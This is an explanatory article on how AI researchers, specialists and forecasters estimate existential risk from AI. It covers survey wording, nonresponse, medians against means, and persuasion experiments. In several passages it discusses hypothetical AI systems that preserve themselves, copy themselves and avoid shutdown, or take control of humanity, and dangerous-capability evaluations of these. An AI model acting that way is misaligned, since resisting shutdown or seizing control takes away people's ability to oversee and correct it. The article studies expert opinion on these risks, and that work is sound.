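Most people whose estimates of AI risk reach the news volunteered them. In a survey, researchers ask a whole group the same question, which can show how common each view is, but the results still depend on who replies and how the question is worded. The surveys below cover people who build or study AI, and separate ones cover economists.

### Asking thousands of researchers for a number

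The most widely quoted figures come from a survey in autumn 2023, when Katja Grace and several colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues. About 15% (2,778 people) replied, according to the *FAQ* in which AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, defends its methods. The organisers paid participants and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that views about extinction would have little influence on who replied.

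Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about catastrophe, chosen at random. All three described the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What causes the outcome | Share of respondents | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances | half | 5% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems | a quarter | 10% |
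| future AI advances, within the next 100 years | a quarter | 5% |

These medians are hard to reconcile, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more probable than all of those ways together. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. Random assignment should have made the three groups alike, so the wording probably caused the difference. Psychologists have often found that people give an outcome a higher probability when the question names a specific way it could happen. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the median can double if a few of them answer 10% instead of 5%.

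Wording made a much larger difference to questions about timing. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two questions describe nearly the same achievement, since an occupation is a collection of tasks.

Ezra Karger and colleagues found an even larger effect in a different group. They first showed people how small some familiar risks are, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, and then asked them to give the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than under the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that this has happened only once, and that someone who means a tiny probability would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. These replies are reasonable, but they don't show what AI researchers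 would say if asked the same way.

### Why the mean is three times the median

The 1,321 people who answered the first version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. News reports have used both figures as "what researchers think". The two differ so much because the answers are skewed, with many close to zero and a few very high. Eleven imaginary researchers reproduce the pattern:

0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, **5%**, 10%, 15%, 25%, 50%, 70%.

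The median of the eleven answers is 5%, and the mean is about 16%. The two highest answers make up two-thirds of the sum. If the highest answer were 95% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 18.5% and the median would not change. If the five lowest answers were all 0%, the median would still be 5% and the mean would barely change.

Neither the median nor the mean describes the group well. The median gives no sign of the answers of 50% and 70%, and the mean is higher than eight of the eleven answers. AI Impacts also points out that when experts give such different answers to one question, most of them must be quite far from the truth, whatever it is.

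### The people who did not reply

About 85% of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted did not respond. Critics suspected that worried people were more willing to take part, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the results were biased towards alarm.

Simple arithmetic shows how much such a bias could do. Let *s* be the share of respondents who gave at least 5%, and suppose that people with that view were *r* times as likely to reply as everyone else. Then

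share among all researchers = s / (s + r × (1 − s)).

If half of respondents put the risk at 5% or more, and people with that view were twice as likely to reply as others, the true share is a third. The median would then fall below 5%, but a third of the field would still see a substantial risk. In the worst case, in which no nonrespondents would have said 5% or more, the respondents who did say so would still make up about 7.5% of everyone invited, or roughly 1,400 published researchers.

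The organisers also have some direct evidence about bias. Women replied about two-thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so this had little effect on the results. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often but gave higher risks, so their low response rate lowered the overall estimate. The most useful evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Concern about those effects is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, and their median was also 5%.

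That last result reduces the concern about sampling bias but casts doubt on the 5% figure. If people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as the rest of the field, researchers may be entering 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers are unwilling to dismiss the risk, but weak evidence that the risk is close to 5%.

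### Asking about worries instead

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that surveys should not ask researchers for such predictions. They say that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They cite work in the sociology of technology that found that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed.

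In the summer of 2024, researchers emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers, offered no payment, and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited, which leaves more room for nonresponse bias than in Grace's survey.

Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to the question about worries, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job loss. Karanam sorted most of the answers by hand and, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, calls the result "a clear corrective" to media hype about extinction.

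The survey result corrects the impression that AI researchers think mainly about extinction, but it does not show that they consider extinction improbable. Someone who sees a 5% chance of human extinction and is certain that fake videos will disrupt the next election might well name the videos. No worry reached 11%, so a low share for any one of them is weak evidence of how many people take it seriously.

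The count also depends on how the team grouped the answers. Separately, 4.0% of people worried about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, and 1.0% worried about human disempowerment. Because one answer could have up to three labels, the share of people with at least one of these three worries could be from 4.0% to 8.4%.

AI Impacts accepts that researchers' guesses are unreliable but gives two reasons to collect them anyway. First, the answers disproved an earlier claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. Second, every decision to speed up or restrain a technology relies on a guess about its effects, whether or not anyone writes the guess down. The second reason is hard to dispute, because a government can use a list of worries to decide what to examine, but not how much to spend on preventing each harm.

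The UCL team also asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, is inevitable, and 51% agreed. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. People's expectations of AI apparently shape their worries even when they aren't asked for a forecast.

### Surveys of people who work on AI risk

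Other surveys have polled specialists in AI risk. In February 2026, a survey for the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety, collected responses from 59 people who agreed to make their answers public. Each gave a date by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. The middle half of those dates ran from about 2032 to 2037. In Grace's 2023 survey, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

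The two surveys asked about different achievements more than two years apart, and AI advanced considerably in that time, so part of the difference must come from the questions and the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel reduces this problem by surveying the same experts repeatedly. Selection probably explains much of the rest. People who expect AGI in 2120 have little reason to make AI safety a career, and those who care most about AI's present harms are more likely to join the separate field of AI ethics and would probably not attend such a summit. The safety leaders' closer agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

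For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group of 272 specialists from 37 countries, including researchers and policy advisers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 participants completed all three.

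For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic, which let them express more uncertainty than a single number would. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage of similar scale to something like democracy. If organisations took no new precautions, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but they still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance.

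Much of the gap between these figures and the lowest forecasts comes from how catastrophe is defined. A $100 billion loss that kills nobody counts as a catastrophe here, but not under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. The figures are high even for this broader definition. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of at least one catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap, and the experts never estimated the combined chance. Their experts may also be more worried than most, since some volunteered through a public form and each rated only the risks in their own speciality.

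The experts' middle estimates of harm clustered around "substantial", which meant up to 99 casualties or losses of up to $100 million. However, they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no past cases to learn from, such as AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. This disagreement greatly affects the expected harm, even though it concerns outcomes at the edge of the distribution. If one expert gives a million deaths a 2% chance and another gives it 30%, the first expects 20,000 deaths from that outcome alone and the second expects 300,000, even if they agree about all the milder, more likely outcomes.

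### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Many people in AI safety believe that sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

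Roughly 78% of the respondents agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". These shares add up to about 120%, so at least about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may think the danger is exaggerated but still want experts to look into it.

Field found that answers to several statements tended to go together. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own were more likely to think that we can always turn off a misbehaving system and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves were more likely to think researchers should worry. Field calls these worldviews AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". They are clusters of opinions rather than separate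 camps of people. Field counted two opinions as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one opinion accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

The evidence on familiarity comes from questions about technical terms such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

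Field suggests that scepticism may therefore come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data fit equally well with another explanation, that people who already worry about AI go on to read about AI safety, or even work in it, and learn the terms as a result.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, but about ten safety researchers could account for most of it. On a five-point scale, their agreement that the risks are overstated averaged about 1.7 points lower than that of the other hundred respondents. If their familiarity with the term was also two points higher, on a scale where answers had a standard deviation of 1.4, the differences between the two groups would create a correlation of about −0.17, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion. Testing the familiarity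 explanation would require measuring the correlation among academics alone.

An experiment is better evidence because it changes what people know and then measures what they think. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. It also tested the effect of a few minutes of reading rather than of knowing a field.

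Grace's survey counts against a strong version of the familiarity explanation. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk as the whole group, and those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or only somewhat higher answers. If ignorance kept people calm, the first group should have given much lower estimates than the second. Conversely, Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could claim that worry comes from unfamiliarity with how real systems behave. The objection about self-selection applies to that claim too.

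### Laboratories and universities

Interviews can uncover reasons that agree-disagree scales leave out. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If such a system could design a better successor, and that successor a better one still, progress might speed up until people could no longer follow or control it. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

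Twenty of the 25 people interviewed considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. These proportions may not hold for the field as a whole. The interviewers invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 through their own contacts and recommendations, and sought out people who had thought about the subject.

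The more useful finding is a divide within the group. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement of current methods. Academics more often expected serious obstacles that would require new ideas. The interviewees offered several explanations:

- Company researchers have seen at first hand how fast the systems improved and how often earlier objections turned out to be wrong.
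- Academics remember decades of failed promises about AI, and their profession rewards criticism. One said that anyone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".
- People who already believe in rapid progress leave universities to join the companies.
- Companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

Only the first of these explanations gives an outsider a reason to trust the companies' researchers more. The interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes, and the first author alone developed the categories for sorting the answers. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student doubted that the language models of 2025 could produce a groundbreaking idea. About a year later, an AI system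 proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a completely new construction. This supports the companies' view of what AI can do, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the result, but it isn't evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would end badly.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a real risk that AI's capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The number of signatures does not indicate what share of their colleagues would refuse to sign.

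*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. How well this result represents the field depends on who received the survey, how many replied and what alternatives they were offered. It also can't be translated into a P(doom), because a researcher who puts the risk at 2% may want to slow down because they consider 2% far too high, while another may be worried about unemployment.

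### What the arguments turn on

If two people disagree about AI because they have different moral values, more evidence about AI will not resolve their disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out whether differences in moral values explain disagreements about AI. They analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, mostly with scientists and technologists.

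They used AI language models to break each guest's opinion into the premises that support it, including unstated ones. Two models did each step separately and a third combined their work. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The conclusions clashed in 82% of the 9,182 pairs, and for those pairs the models looked for premises that contradicted each other. They counted a contradiction as a root if it would remain after the speakers had resolved the others.

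Guests naturally contradict each other more often about the kinds of things they discuss more. The analysis therefore compares each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
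| Definitions | about 5% | about 4% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts, and about one in nine are about values. One pair is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will become powerful gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects many well-behaved AI systems to contain a bad one, as spam filters contain spam. Yampolskiy responds that there is no second chance after extinction.

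In arguments about AI companions, by contrast, values made up about a third of the contradictions, somewhat more than their share of the premises. One guest cited evidence that talking to a chatbot reduces loneliness, and another did not dispute it but doubted that comfort from a machine is the kind of connection people need. The sample was small, so the excess could be due to chance. Still, the contrast suggests that the method can detect a clash of values when there is one.

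Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover the later step, in which the models identified conflicting premises. Guests on one podcast don't represent the field, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that persuaded them. The choice of topic also limits the role of values, because whether AI will destroy humanity is a question about what will happen. Values would probably play a larger part in arguments about whether to pause AI development, where people must weigh a risk to everyone against a delay in cures and wealth.

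The podcast analysis and Field's survey use very different methods but point to the same central disagreement. Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments on each side and found that optimists tend to think of AI as something people design, which will lack any drive to harm us because nobody builds one in. Pessimists think of it as something whose abilities and goals emerge in training, in ways its makers can't foresee. This is close to Field's contrast between a tool and an agent. The disagreement is partly about how AI systems behave, so evidence can bear on it.

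## Experiments in which forecasters tried to persuade each other

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and superforecasters debate existential risks for four months to see how arguing would affect their views. Few of them changed their minds. A smaller study the following year examined why.

### The tournament of 2022

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, which works for questions that resolve within months. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works badly for existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and few early events reliably indicate the long-run outcome. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, therefore also rewarded things the organisers could measure straight away. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential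 Risks”* (2023), participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

There were 169 participants. The institute's summary, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts give the same two numbers the other way round. The tournament had four stages:

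1. Each participant made forecasts alone and wrote down the reasons.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and both revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers combined these into mixed teams, so that the two groups had to deal with each other's arguments.
4. Each team read another team's explanations, and participants made their final revisions.

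The median AI expert ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. "Extinction" included a fall in world population to below 5,000. The two groups gave 12% and 2.13% for a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure implies that experts thought about a quarter of such catastrophes would end in extinction, and superforecasters a little under a fifth. Dividing medians is a rough method, but the similar ratios suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

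Participants who had argued the most changed their forecasts no more than the rest, and offering money for persuading others made little difference. Several participants later blamed the format. One recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, where replies often took more than a week and the original train of thought was lost by then. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

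The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some critics complained instead that the experts included too few people who could make a strong case for AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb them.

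### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was designed to answer these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues released the results in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published them in December 2025.

The researchers chose 11 sceptics from people who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters. They also chose 11 "concerned" participants whom they expected to say more than 10%, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, most of which had a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80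 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This was defined as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. A world in which AI takes control but leaves billions of people alive would not count.

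| | Median at start | Range at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Most of the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. One had reconsidered how often other animals died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from extinction to AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts on reflection and four lowered them.

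Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap: that the two sides had not engaged properly, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they disagreed about how the world works in general.

### Whether they understood each other

At the end of the project, each side listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists matched well. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory should not count for much without real examples. Concerned participants attributed much the same points to the sceptics. The sceptics could also explain why concerned participants worried about rapid progress, careless companies and instrumental convergence.

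This makes it unlikely that the disagreement persisted simply because each side didn't know the other's arguments. The report calls the evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in its summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, because people can repeat an argument without understanding why others find it convincing, the researchers judged the match themselves, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

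The sceptics also spent far more hours on the project than the concerned participants. They read a set of essays on AI risk that the funder's staff had recommended, and most attended sessions with AI risk experts. The concerned participants had no equivalent programme of sceptical material. The study was therefore a better test of whether hearing the case for concern would worry sceptics than of whether spending more time with critics would reassure worried people.

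Karger doubts that more time would have helped. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), he said there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. Nobody has tried it, so there is no evidence against it either.

### What could change a mind by 2030

If the two sides disagreed about the near future, they would find out fairly soon that one of them was wrong. The researchers and participants collected about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main question. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a 2030 deadline. Participants said how likely each event was and what they would think about existential catastrophe if it happened.

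A useful crux has to be both informative and uncertain. An event that would transform someone's opinion is worth little as a crux if that person is sure it won't happen. The study combined the two in a measure called value of information. Its own illustration is a person who gives a catastrophe a 25% chance and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, the person's forecast falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal the present forecast:

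0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

To measure how much the person expects to learn, we need a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, which is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The value of information is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer is known. With logarithms to base 10, that is

H(25%) − [0.2 × H(6.2%) + 0.8 × H(29.7%)] = 0.244 − 0.232 ≈ 0.013.

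Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth the full 0.244, so this crux provides about 5% of that value. Concerned participants typically got about 5% from the question that was most informative for each of them, and sceptics got about 10%.

The most informative questions were quite different for the two groups. The median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers said by 2030 that their own estimates had halved. (Two of the five, Neel Nanda and Paul Christiano, were still publicly alarmed in autumn 2026.) The median sceptic's forecast would not change in that case. Sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, which would raise the sceptics' median tenfold, to 1%. Each side trusted people who already reasoned as it did, as Elga's argument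 about peers would predict.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. For the median person in each group, neither US economic growth of 4% a year or more until 2030 nor a law requiring companies to test AI systems before release would change their forecast of AI risk.

One of the less informative questions asked whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. Sceptics gave this a 20% chance and concerned participants 10%. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026 almost certainly meets the spirit of the question. By their own conditional forecasts, the median sceptic should now be at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, the same as when the study ended.

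### The best shared crux

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how far learning the answer to each question would reduce the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant, because a question can be informative for both without bringing them closer together. The best question by this measure was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid shutdown "in the wild". It was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, but for the typical pair it was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

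That pair had the aliases Blake, a sceptic at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%.

| Result of the evaluation question | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Both would move in the same direction, so a finding of dangerous abilities would leave them further apart. They would come closer only if 2030 arrived without one. Blake thought a "yes" had a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, and the study used a compromise of about 22%. The expected gap is then

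0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

one point less than before. The report's own figure, a reduction of 5.35%, comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement.

Even that small gain depends on whose probability of a "yes" we use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today, because she can't expect her own forecast to change on average and Blake's hardly moves whatever happens. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. It shrinks only because he thinks a "yes" is less likely than she does.

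The median sceptic would react more strongly to a "yes" than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave that answer only a 1% chance. A consistent forecaster at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because the average of their future forecasts would then be higher than their present one. The sceptics' small expected updates therefore result partly from their low starting point and are a poor measure of how open they are to evidence.

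Evaluators' results got closer to a "yes" up to 2025 but did not reach it. METR, then called ARC Evals, found in early 2023 that GPT-4 could not replicate on its own. In August 2025 it judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a serious risk of this kind. That December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two leading models had passed more than 60% of its tests of self-replication skills, but thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Much stronger models have come out since. A "yes" requires an evaluator to find all three abilities together in realistic conditions, so high scores on separate tests would not be enough. One sceptic had already objected that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely" for a model that posed no danger.

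People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. One question was about two separate incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median forecast for an existential catastrophe after such "warning shots" was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a fuller version. The second figure was lower than their forecast without any warning shots. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts within weeks because politicians had started to take notice.

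### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. They were also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

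| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The two groups' estimates of the total risk over a thousand years are close by either of two calculations. The study subtracted the last row from 100%, which gives 40% for concerned participants and 30% for sceptics. Adding the sceptics' medians for the three periods gives almost 40% instead, because medians of separate answers need not sum to 100%.

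The longer period is only part of the reason. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's median was less than five times the sceptics' for the wider set of outcomes, but more than 150 times for existential catastrophe. The sceptics thought AI could do harm this century but mostly doubted that it would kill everyone, especially intentionally. The concerned group's median for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%.

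Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force determining the future, with as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. Not all of them considered this a bad outcome. The median year was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said "never".

Sceptics expected AI to outthink people in nearly every line of work by 2100 but not to take over until 350 years later, which is an odd combination. They explained that the last few per cent of tasks might be the important ones, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the AI it had built. Their median estimate of the chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed was about 20%, compared with 4% for the other group. If those delays turn out to be short, the sceptics' long-run view implies a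 much higher risk this century.

There is no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead. Most research on forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years. People who have no idea may settle on a moderate number such as 30% or 40%, so two groups can give similar forecasts without sharing any view about AI.

### Opposite starting points

The fourth explanation was that the groups disagreed about much more than AI. Sceptics tended to assume that big changes take a long time and that detailed theories of the future usually fail. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would go extinct, while the concerned participants thought it was that humans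 would survive alongside something much smarter.

A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described how sceptics list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned people do the same with everything that must go right for it to survive. Suppose extinction requires five failures, each with a 30% chance given the ones before. The chance of extinction is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Now suppose survival requires five successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before. The chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves 67% for extinction. Every step looks reasonable, but the two answers differ by a factor of more than 250, mostly because of which outcome was broken into steps.

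The 22 participants also disagreed about what a year of global economic growth above 15% would imply about the danger from AI. Ten thought it would be a sign of greater danger, eight a sign of less, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that such growth would require AI powerful enough to be a threat, and others that it would require AI that people had learned to control.

In the tournament, people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which offers some support for a difference in worldview. But that pattern could also arise if some people use larger numbers than others. The researchers inferred worldviews from participants' comments, after the other explanations had failed to account for the gap, and did not measure them directly. This explanation therefore has weaker support than the one about long-term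 expectations, which participants did forecast.

### A talk that moved its audience

In March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares ran a survey at a public event at Harvard. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and co-wrote the book under discussion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin presented counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions.

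*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports results from 89 of the roughly 180 people present, who completed matching surveys before and after the event. They estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 stayed in the same range.

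| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| a moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| a great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This hour-long talk had more effect on newcomers than four months of the tournament had on its forecasters. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the results leave out half of them. The organisers collected the second set of answers straight after the talk, when people may have wanted to please the speaker, and no later survey checked whether the change lasted. The newcomers had also not heard an equally committed opponent, and a sceptic such as LeCun might have moved them the other way.

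Before the event, people familiar with the arguments gave about the same risk estimates as people who weren't, so the difference in how much the two groups changed their estimates probably comes from how much was new to them. People learn very little from an argument they have already heard many times. The table's "expert" row adds almost no evidence because it covers only two people.

### Why so few forecasters moved

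Log odds are the natural scale for comparing very small probabilities with moderate ones. On that scale, the median sceptic in the 2023 study moved about 3% of the way to the concerned group's starting point, and the median concerned participant moved 5% of the way to the sceptics'. If each group had given the other's forecast the same weight as its own, both would have arrived at a probability of about 1.8%.

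Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think irrationality explains part of the tournament's result. They argue that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when nobody will check their answers and embarrass them. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

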